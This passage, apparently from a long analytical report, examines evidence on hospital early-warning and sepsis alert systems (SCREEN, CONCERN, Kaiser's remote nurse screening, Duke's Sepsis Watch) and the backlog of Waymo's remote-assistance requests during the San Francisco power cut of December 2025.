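The real trial had 45 wards in nine groups and ten planned periods of two months, according to its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*. While a ward's alerts were hidden, the software still recorded them, so the researchers knew which patients it would have flagged. This design suits hospitals that intend to introduce a tool everywhere but can't do it all at once. But most of the data with alerts hidden come from early in the trial, and most of the data with alerts shown come from late in it, so anything else that changes over time can distort the comparison. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, began a few months after this trial did.

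Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarizes intensive-care trials, gives these results for the 60,055 patients analyzed:

| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 |
| Needed drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 |
| Emergency "code blue" call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| Began kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
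| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |

A ratio below 1 favors showing the alerts. The confidence interval for deaths ran from 0.77 to 0.93, so the adjusted 15% reduction was statistically significant even though the raw death rates were almost identical.

Such a large gap between raw and adjusted results isn't necessarily a sign of error. Suppose an alert really does cut deaths by 15%, but patients' risk doubles during the trial:

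| | Early months | Late months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts hidden | 400 deaths in 20,000 (2.0%) | 400 deaths in 10,000 (4.0%) | 800 deaths in 30,000 (2.7%) |
| Alerts shown | 170 deaths in 10,000 (1.7%) | 680 deaths in 20,000 (3.4%) | 850 deaths in 30,000 (2.8%) |

The alert helps in both halves of this invented trial, yet more patients die overall with it than without it. Something similar may have happened in SCREEN. Of the patients treated while alerts were visible, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only if the model captures how risk changed over time. If the pandemic affected some wards much more than others, a model that assumes risk changed the same way in every ward could show a false benefit or hide part of a real one.

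This reliance on adjustment is the main objection to the trial. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that the benefit is tiny and that the trial should have counted all deaths within 90 days, not only those in hospital. A patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. The article wrongly describes the raw figures as a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or one death prevented per 1,000 patients, when the raw death rate was slightly higher with the alerts. The published adjusted estimate was one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

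The software flagged 14.6% of patients when staff could see its alerts and 17.6% when the alerts were hidden. If the adjusted estimate is right, staff had to respond to about 30 flagged patients to prevent one death, which most hospitals would consider very worthwhile.

Staff did respond. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%. On wards with hidden alerts the figures were about 12%, probably because some patients moved between wards. Flagged patients also received more tests and treatment when staff could see the alerts, as HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) also reports:

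| Share of flagged patients | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

These changes look too small to explain the drop in deaths. About 8 in 100 flagged patients, or about 1 in 100 of all screened patients, received early fluids that they otherwise wouldn't have. The adjusted estimate implies one death prevented per 200 screened patients, so fluids alone would have to save nearly half of those extra patients. Extra antibiotics reached a similar number of patients. Some of the benefit could have come from giving the same treatment earlier, or from closer observation. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* mentions better communication between nurses and doctors after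 an alert. Even so, the true effect is probably smaller than 15%.

The apparent harms depend on the same adjustment. Applying the adjusted ratios to the rates with hidden alerts gives about five fewer deaths and about seven more patients starting kidney replacement therapy per 1,000 patients. COVID-19 often damages the kidneys, so the pandemic could explain the increase in kidney replacement therapy if the model didn't fully correct for it. But someone who accepts the adjusted fall in deaths has little reason to dismiss the adjusted harms. Antibiotics can cause *C. difficile* infections, so the increase in those would also fit with more antibiotic treatment. The rise in code blue calls is harder to interpret because a call doesn't always mean that a patient's heart has stopped.

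### CONCERN: a score built from nurses' attention

CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses, uses nurses' behavior to calculate a patient's risk, while most warning scores use the patient's measurements. The software analyzes when and how often nurses assess a patient and what they document, and it calculates a new risk score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

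Nurses often notice deterioration before routine vital signs show it, according to *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015). A nurse may see that a man is paler than he was in the morning, or that he answers more slowly. These signs add no points to his NEWS2 score if his pulse, breathing and blood pressure are still normal. But she may come back after one hour instead of four, take an extra set of readings and add a comment to the chart. Even if the readings look unremarkable, an extra set taken at 3:00 am shows that something worried her.

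Other staff may never learn that a nurse is worried about a patient. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which sets out the idea behind CONCERN, notes that colleagues rarely read nurses' comments in electronic records. On a paper chart, a nurse could draw attention to a concern by circling a value in red or putting a colored sheet at the front. CONCERN is meant to restore that kind of signal by showing its score to the whole care team, especially physicians and nurses, so that they discuss the patient.

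Epic's first sepsis model was flawed because it picked up clinicians' suspicions, so it alerted doctors to what they already suspected. CONCERN picks up nurses' worries, which may not have reached the doctor, so passing them on can change the patient's care. It would presumably be much less useful on a ward where nurses already call the doctor whenever they are uneasy.

Sarah Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions in total, to use the score or continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Unlike in SCREEN, the raw and adjusted results agree on the direction of the effect. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System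 (EWS)*, the project's own page, gives an adjusted reduction of 35.6% in the risk of death.

The page also lists an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but the journal has since corrected that figure. Yin and colleagues give the corrected ratio as 0.96, or a stay about 4% shorter.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. Many studies count these transfers as a bad outcome, but in this trial they may be how the score helped, by getting patients to intensive care in time. Liu, reviewing the trial for JournalFeed, suggests that hospitals should increase their intensive-care capacity before adopting such a system. If a hospital's intensive-care beds are already full, an earlier warning might only add to the number of patients waiting for one.

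The main reason for doubt is the size of the effect. A reduction of more than a third would be extraordinary for a system that displays a score, and no other large trial of a warning system has found an effect close to that size. Randomizing units instead of patients also leaves more room for chance differences, because a cancer ward and an orthopedic ward admit very different people and 74 units may not balance out perfectly. The system's developers also ran the trial. None of this shows the result is wrong, but a second trial by a different team would be more useful than further analysis of the first.

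The team's follow-up analyses don't settle the matter. In one, patients who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care were less likely to die if they came from units with CONCERN. But if the score prompts staff to transfer more patients, some of the extra ones will be less ill, and the death rate after transfer will fall even if nobody benefits. In another, which covered 54 patients who later developed sepsis, those who moved to intensive care sooner after their score rose were less likely to die, and all who waited more than 36 hours died. This comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS one and includes far fewer patients.

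A score like this also depends on how nurses at each hospital keep records. Columbia's page lists a study that found differences in nursing documentation between teaching hospitals, community hospitals and rehabilitation centers. If a hospital told its nurses to record less, or a ward was too busy for extra checks, a patient's score could stay low while he got worse. The method predicted deterioration in an independent test on data from 208 US hospitals, but this doesn't show that using it reduces deaths.

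### Before-and-after evidence and inconclusive trials

The University of California San Diego's COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model, has weaker evidence. Researchers compared emergency patients before and after the hospitals switched it on, and reported fewer sepsis deaths afterwards. Like the before-and-after studies of NEWS, this study can't separate the tool's effect from other changes over the same period. Wong and colleagues note that COMPOSER and TREWS have generally better published accuracy than Epic's second sepsis model, but better accuracy doesn't strengthen the before-and-after comparison.

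Smaller randomized trials haven't shown a clear benefit. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven trials of sepsis alerts with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, with a margin of error from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that measured it, patients received antibiotics only five minutes sooner on average. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to recommend screening for sepsis. Their search ended in June 2024, before SCREEN appeared. SCREEN's estimate for deaths is close to theirs, and differs mainly in being statistically significant because the trial was larger.

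A randomized trial in Thailand did find faster treatment. The 2025 review reports that 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% in the other group. Yin and colleagues combined this trial with MetroHealth's and couldn't rule out that alerts slowed treatment, partly because waiting times in both trials were heavily skewed.

Their own review is the most recent and covers deterioration from any cause. They found 28 randomized trials, but only six were comparable enough for the main analysis of deaths and six for that of intensive-care transfers. The table shows odds ratios compared with usual care, with margins of error in brackets:

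| | Death | Transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts based on fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Scores from predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Every range includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all of these comparisons as very low and warn against reading the table as a ranking. They left SCREEN out of the main analysis because it counted deaths up to 90 days, and CONCERN because it mixed ordinary wards with intensive care. Adding SCREEN moved the estimate for rule-based alerts to 0.86, but the range was still 0.53 to 1.41. The range stayed wide because the method allows for real differences between hospitals, and there were too few trials to estimate how large those differences are.

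The unfavorable estimate for predictive models comes from only two trials, and one of them had a serious flaw. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested a display of patients' predicted risk on an 85-bed heart ward over 10,422 hospital visits. They randomly assigned groups of beds to have the display or not, and staff didn't have to respond to it in any particular way. Yin and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias because clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with the display. Staff evidently thought the display was useful, but moving these patients made it look more dangerous than it was.

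### Does a more accurate score help patients more?

Nobody has shown that more sophisticated warning scores save more lives. SCREEN used one of the crudest scores and reported a significant drop in deaths, while several more sophisticated models have not been shown in randomized trials to save lives. No randomized trial has directly compared fixed rules, predictive models and continuous monitoring.

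A popular explanation is that how staff respond matters more than the score. In SCREEN, staff acknowledged alerts for nearly three quarters of flagged patients. The October 2026 commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the first Epic model's alerts in 2023. Gallo and colleagues found fewer emergencies at Stanford when a mediocre score was paired with a joint bedside review. At Kaiser Permanente, remote nurses check alerts before they reach the ward.

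CONCERN doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its score was also displayed to inform staff, like the one on the heart ward, yet it had the largest reported drop in deaths. Possibly CONCERN gave doctors information they didn't have, while the heart ward's display summarized data they could already see. This is a guess, and the difference could also be due to chance or to patients moving between beds. Accuracy must matter at some point too, since even the best response team can't help a patient whom nobody flags.

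Yin and colleagues caution that existing trials can't show whether a warning's accuracy or the response to it matters more, because none of them varied the two separately. A trial could vary them separately by giving some wards a simple score and others a better one, then randomly assigning half of each group a dedicated response team. Such a trial would have to be very large. SCREEN's researchers calculated that they needed 65,250 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 3.13% to 2.46%, and they were comparing only two groups.

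## Remote nurses who screen alerts: Kaiser Permanente and Duke

Most warning systems send alerts straight to the staff caring for the patient. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, and Duke University Hospital in North Carolina send them first to a remote nurse, who reviews the case and calls someone closer to the patient. Of the hospital arrangements, these are the most like a robot operations center.

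### Kaiser's twelve-hour warning

Every hour, Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor estimates the risk that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. Kaiser built the model from 649,418 hospital stays, 19,153 of which involved a deterioration (Escobar and colleagues, 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and the length of the stay so far.

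Kaiser's model, which has an AUROC of 0.82, raises an alert when the estimated risk reaches 8%. At that threshold, it catches 49% of deteriorations and produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser accepts missing about half of the cases so that a small team can handle the workload. If the risk estimates are accurate, at least 8% of the alerts are true, so nurses check at most 12 or 13 patients for each one who deteriorates within the prediction window.

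After an alert, the staff follow a fixed sequence:

1. A specially trained nurse, working remotely, reads the patient's chart.
2. The remote nurse contacts the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital, who carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's physician.
3. The physician can begin a rescue plan, which may include an early move to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.
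4. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that the hospital's staff complete the program's steps.

The rapid response nurses work around the clock and have no regular patients, so responding to an alert doesn't take them away from another patient.

In a pilot that began at two hospitals in November 2013, Kaiser showed clinicians the scores on their own dashboards and updated them every six hours. For the wider rollout, it removed the scores from those dashboards and added a central team, according to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*. Kaiser Permanente said in a 2020 statement that having off-site nurses sort the alerts spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

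### Fewer deaths, for unknown reasons

Kaiser introduced the program at its other 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019. The three hospitals with the most expected deteriorations went first, in random order. Managers scheduled the other 16 based on geography and when the teams that set up the program were available. The schedule was therefore much less random than in SCREEN, where every ward's start date was assigned at random.

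Escobar and colleagues retrospectively calculated scores for patients at hospitals that didn't yet have the program. This let them compare patients whose alerts led to a response with patients who would have triggered an alert if the program had been running. The second group also included patients from the year before the rollout. The study counted every patient who reached the threshold, however quickly staff responded, so it avoids the main weakness of the TREWS comparison.

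| | Program running | Program not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Spent time in intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program, with a margin of error from 10% to 22%. The estimated absolute difference was 3.8 percentage points. If the program caused all of that difference, it prevented about one death for every 26 patients who triggered an alert, close to the figure of about 30 implied by SCREEN. Deaths didn't rise among ward patients without alerts, so there is no sign that the program drew attention away from them.

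The paper also estimates that the program prevented 520 deaths a year, a figure that Patient Safety Solutions repeats in a commentary. That looks slightly too high, because multiplying the paper's rate of 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible stays by its 153,000 stays a year gives about 460.

The results for individual hospitals raise a further doubt. Adding up the published figures shows that deaths after an alert fell from about 21% to 16% at the first six hospitals to start the program, and from about 20% to 11% at the last six, which started between mid-November 2018 and mid-January 2019. A new program is unlikely to work best in its first few weeks. Follow-up seems to have stopped when the study ended in February 2019, and the researchers counted patients with incomplete outcomes as survivors, which would make results look better at the hospitals that started late. Deaths may also have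 been falling everywhere, although the adjusted analysis allowed for trends over time. The last six hospitals contributed only 7% of the stays in the program group, so they can't explain the overall result.

Nobody knows how the program reduced deaths, if it did. The researchers found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments they gave. Patients with the program were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but such referrals would hardly explain why fewer patients died. Staff may have given the same treatments sooner, but the researchers couldn't reconstruct exactly when clinicians acted. Escobar and colleagues accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could be responsible instead.

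All 21 hospitals eventually adopted the program. The evaluation ended only weeks after the last one joined, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted.

### Sepsis Watch and its dashboard

Duke built its own system, Sepsis Watch, after earlier alerts failed. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that an earlier pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The new system therefore had a nurse screen alerts before they reached the emergency doctors.

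Duke's clinicians also thought that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up, not from failing to notice the illness. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. Sepsis Watch predicts who will need these steps and also tracks them.

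Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates how likely each patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets them. A tablet shows the results on a card for each patient. The card is black if the patient meets the criteria and red if the model's risk score is above 60%.

A rapid response nurse carries the tablet during a 12-hour shift while doing other work around the hospital, and phones the emergency doctor about every patient with a red or black card. If the doctor decides the patient doesn't need sepsis treatment, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs it, the nurse moves the card to a treatment list and follows the patient until staff complete the recommended steps. The nurse can't diagnose sepsis or start treatment independently.

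The team chose the threshold during a three-month silent trial, taking into account an agreed limit of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check that the threshold made sense. About 20% of the alerts at that threshold were true. The average load was far below the limit, at about 7 high-risk patients a day, plus 14 who already met the criteria for sepsis. Two thirds of the nurse's calls were therefore about the second group, so much of the job was making sure that someone treated them. Some hours are busier than the daily average, and several cards may appear while the nurse is at an emergency on another floor.

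An early version of the dashboard let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours. Duke removed this feature so that every patient stayed visible. A list can keep patients visible more easily than a pop-up can, because a card that stays on a screen doesn't interrupt anyone.

### Persuading the emergency doctors

The plan was for a nurse to see a card and make a call. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins studied what the nurses had to do to make this work. Their research at Duke included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. They call the nurses' extra effort "repair work" because the new tool had disrupted established ways of working and the nurses had to mend them.

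Rank was part of the difficulty, because doctors normally tell nurses what is wrong with a patient, and here nurses were phoning doctors to suggest a diagnosis. The nurses also hadn't seen the patients, though the doctors usually had. According to Royer (2020), who summarized the study, some emergency doctors didn't consider sepsis a priority for their department and complained that the calls interfered with their professional judgment.

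Nurses learned to pick good times to talk to doctors. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk based on the study, describes how they used their knowledge of the team's schedules and asked doctors how they were doing to judge their mood. The job description didn't include this work, and it would be easy to overlook when estimating how long an alert takes to handle.

The nurses also had to defend scores they couldn't explain, because the model gives no reasons for them. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, describes being asked why a patient had been flagged: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Nurses therefore began reading the patient's chart before they phoned, so they could give the doctor more than a risk score. For example, a nurse might add that the patient's blood pressure has been dropping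 since noon and nobody has ordered a lactate test, which the doctor can check. Kaiser had made chart review an official step, but the Duke nurses came up with it themselves.

Some problems were simpler to fix. At first the rapid response nurse asked the charge nurse, who managed patients' arrival in the emergency department, to tell the bedside nurse which treatments were still due. Sendak and colleagues found that this didn't work well, so the rapid response nurse began calling the bedside nurse directly. Duke also started using a feature of its records software that shows which doctor is covering each patient.

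Elish and Watkins wonder whether the calls improved care just by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds, regardless of what the software predicted. If so, a hospital that bought the model but didn't have nurses make the calls would get little from it. Hospital managers told them that care had "dramatically improved", but that was an impression, not a measurement. Duke's planned trial compares care before and after the launch. Its main outcome is whether patients receive the recommended steps, so even a good result would not show whether fewer people died.

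### The model at four Ohio emergency departments

Duke's developers and a company that had licensed the model later tested it on old records from Summa Health in Ohio. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, analyzed 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. The share of visits with sepsis comes from the preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*:

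| | Akron City | Barberton | Green | Wadsworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| AUROC | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.960 | 0.928 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.177 | 0.216 |

The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average PPV as the threshold drops and the tool catches more cases. A value of 0.25 means that, averaged this way, about one alert in four is true. Staff would still spend most of their time on false alerts, even though the tool might look nearly perfect from its AUROCs alone.

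But 0.25 is much better than guessing, which would produce a value close to the share of cases, only 0.01 to 0.04 here. Because that share varies, the measure is hard to compare between sites. Green had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was so rare there that it also had the lowest area under the precision-recall curve. Half of its visits lasted less than three hours, which probably raised the AUROC, as at Emory and MetroHealth.

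To show the likely workload, the preprint also gives results at different thresholds, with 8 hours of muting after each alert. These are for Akron City, the busiest of the four:

| Threshold | Alerts a day | Sensitivity | PPV | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34 | 92% | 16% | 4.6 hours |
| 0.6 | 29 | 84% | 20% | 4.2 hours |
| 0.9 | 14 | 55% | 26% | 3.9 hours |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 would save five alerts a day but miss about one more case every two days. A department with a nurse to spare might well choose the lower setting. At 0.1, there would be 147 alerts a day. (The preprint's text says that Akron City would get only 7 alerts a day at a PPV of 20%. That would mean one or two true alerts a day, when the reported sensitivity implies almost five.)

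The high AUROCs may be partly due to label leakage, which also affected Epic's first sepsis model. The Duke model's inputs include antibiotics and lactate tests, and a patient can't meet its definition of sepsis until someone orders a blood culture. Valan and colleagues counted predictions right up to the onset of sepsis, when a doctor may already have suspected it. They also left out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival. Because the study used old records, nobody at Summa responded to the alerts, so the results can't show whether the nurses' calls would work there.

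Valan and colleagues report that Duke has used Sepsis Watch continuously since November 2018. The system expanded to the emergency departments of two community hospitals in June 2019. Its long use suggests that staff can tolerate it, which isn't true of many hospital alerts, but it isn't evidence that patients do better.

### When is a screening team worth having?

A central team makes most sense when it serves many sites. At Kaiser's rate, a hospital with 105 ward patients would get three alerts a day, far too few to keep a nurse busy around the clock. The 19 hospitals in the study had roughly 1,500 ward patients at a time, so they would get about 40 alerts a day, or fewer than two an hour. A few remote nurses could check them all, and would see enough cases to become skilled and apply the same standards everywhere. Escobar and colleagues warn that the approach may not be feasible for many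 hospitals. Sharing staff also works best when the sites don't all need help at once, which is also true of Waymo's pool of remote agents.

Screening doesn't always reduce interruptions for bedside staff. At Duke, the nurse calls the doctor about every flagged patient, which is harder to ignore than a pop-up and may be more disruptive. Calling probably works because the system flags only about 21 patients a day in a department with around 200 visits, and because the nurse knows the case.

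Each extra person who reviews an alert also adds delay. At Kaiser, an alert passes through two nurses before it reaches a physician, but a 12-hour warning leaves enough time for this. At Akron City, true alerts came about four hours before sepsis on average, so waiting an hour for a call would use up about a quarter of the warning time. If a robot is blocking a fire station's entrance, there may be no time for a second person to review the alert.

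A remote nurse at Kaiser can also wrongly set an alert aside, and nobody else can catch the mistake because the ward staff can't see the score that prompted the alert. The published results don't show how often this happens. Duke's arrangement is safer in this respect because a patient stays on the first list until the nurse has spoken to the doctor.

The screener depends on the software as well. Sepsis Watch was available for 99.34% of its six-month pilot, so it was down for about 29 hours. Its data also stopped updating once, and a screener could mistake an unchanging list for a quiet shift.

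Both programs also took a lot of staff time. Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the many students and trainees who helped. Kaiser needed remote nurses and, at every hospital, rapid response nurses with no regular patients. The extra rapid response nurses might have saved lives even without the model, but Kaiser didn't test that. Neither Kaiser nor Duke compared using a screening nurse with sending the same alerts straight to the bedside.

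## Waymo's remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

At Kaiser and Duke, software scores every patient and flags those a nurse should check. Waymo's remote agents deal with a driverless taxi only when it sends them a question, rather than monitoring all of them. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, too many questions arrived at once, and some cars blocked streets while they waited for answers.

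### How a car asks for help

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating how driverless-car companies use remote staff. A request goes through four steps:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its path, and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on alone.
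2. Waymo's system matches the question with an available agent who has the training and certification for that type of request.
3. The agent reviews the situation and sends back a piece of information or a suggestion, such as a path around the obstacle.
4. The car's software accepts or rejects the advice, and the agent returns to the pool to wait for a request from another car.

For the simplest requests, an agent checks whether a car is clean or empty. A senior team based in the United States handles collisions, calls with the police and towing. A car can delay acting on an agent's advice. In one of McNamara's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

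McNamara puts the average time from question to answer at "a matter of seconds". A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel one way from the American centers and 0.25 seconds from those in the Philippines, so most of the time must be spent waiting for an agent and on the agent's own work. Some requests could also take much longer than the average. If agents answered 99 requests in 10 seconds each and the hundredth in 20 minutes, the average would be about 22 seconds.

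McNamara explains how Waymo matches requests to qualified agents but doesn't mention ranking them by urgency.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo's public summary of the arrangement, adds that the 70 include the senior team. The cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. Waymo doesn't publish handling times, but if each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a break could answer about three and a half requests per ride.

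According to McNamara, the cars resolve a "vast majority" of requests on their own before an agent answers. These requests resemble false alerts in a hospital, since the car turned out not to need a human. They waste more attention if an agent had already started working on them.

Suppose cars send 1,000 requests and resolve 900 of them without an answer. If agents had already opened all 900, they looked at ten requests for each one that needed an answer. If the software withdrew 800 of the 900 before anyone opened them, agents looked at only 200 requests, half of which needed an answer. McNamara's statement is consistent with both cases, although agents opened five times as many requests in the first.

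Asking early also means an agent may already be looking at the scene by the time a car needs help, which Waymo calls a safety redundancy. The share of requests that cars resolve alone is an imperfect measure of their capability, because slower agents would raise it by giving the cars more time, and a car may resolve its own question wrongly.

The share can also drop when agents are busiest. In a January 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that a car unsure about a dark traffic light waits until an agent deals with its request. Such a request therefore stays in the queue however long the queue gets.

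### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire caused the power cut, which affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post from the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

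The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency submitted for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cope with them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
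| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
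| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes after the surge began. The streets took longer to clear because cars still had to park or drive back to a depot, often past more dark signals. Some later reports may also have been about cars that had stopped earlier. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

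City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services between about 3:00 and 8:00 pm. The calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one took 53 minutes. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in remote assistance requests had slowed its hotline too, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

The hotline delays matter for robot triage because the dispatchers knew which car was blocking an ambulance, but software that ranks cars by urgency couldn't have used this information while the dispatchers were on hold. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

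### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, and its representative cited trade secrets at a regulators' conference on 9 January (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11:00 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops. People had to move the car in the remaining cases, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more.

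SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops. The 829 cars averaged almost two each.

The figure of 1,593 is only a rough guide to the trouble the cars caused. Waymo points out that it includes stops in ordinary congestion and others unrelated to dark signals. But it leaves out stops of less than two minutes, and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) argues that much shorter ones can cause long tailbacks. Taxi drivers compete with Waymo, but their argument is reasonable for junctions without working lights.

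Even at two minutes each, the recorded stops would total 53 hours. The real total could be far higher, but Waymo hasn't published how long the stops lasted. City supervisors asked at the March hearing how long the cars had obstructed traffic, and Waymo declined to say. The Taxi Workers Alliance lists other missing figures, including the number of confirmation requests, the time agents took to answer them and how many cars stalled at junctions.

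The city identified only 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2:00 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these records miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. Most of the 1,593 stops probably went unreported, either because they did little harm or nobody had time to call.

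### Explaining the backlog

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but this one produced a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

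Waymo and Koopman both blame a shortage of help, and they differ mainly over whether Waymo should have prevented it. The timeline partly supports Koopman, because signals had been dark for five hours before requests surged. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with the dark signals during that time, so a suspension at noon would have stopped a service that seemed to be working. Continuing the service for 55 minutes after 5:00 pm is harder to defend, because the company's own figures showed that requests were far above normal.

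Bryant Walker Smith speculates about other causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay for a Stanford research center written mostly before Waymo gave its account. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the agents suggested. Waymo might also have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many to answer, a weakness Smith had seen elsewhere in the industry. Poor sorting could make delays grow faster than the shortage of agents alone would.

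Waymo's later account fits a backlog better than a lost connection. It doesn't describe how the company ordered the queue, so Smith's third explanation remains possible. At the March hearing, Waymo said it was creating a "triage-type" system for prioritizing operational issues. This suggests its earlier methods were inadequate, although SFCTA's summary doesn't make clear whether the new system will rank requests from cars, calls from the emergency services or both.

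### A queue with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows how quickly a backlog can form. All the rates in it are assumptions, because Waymo hasn't published the real ones. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request. Together they clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute:

requests waiting = (200 − 140) × minutes since the surge began

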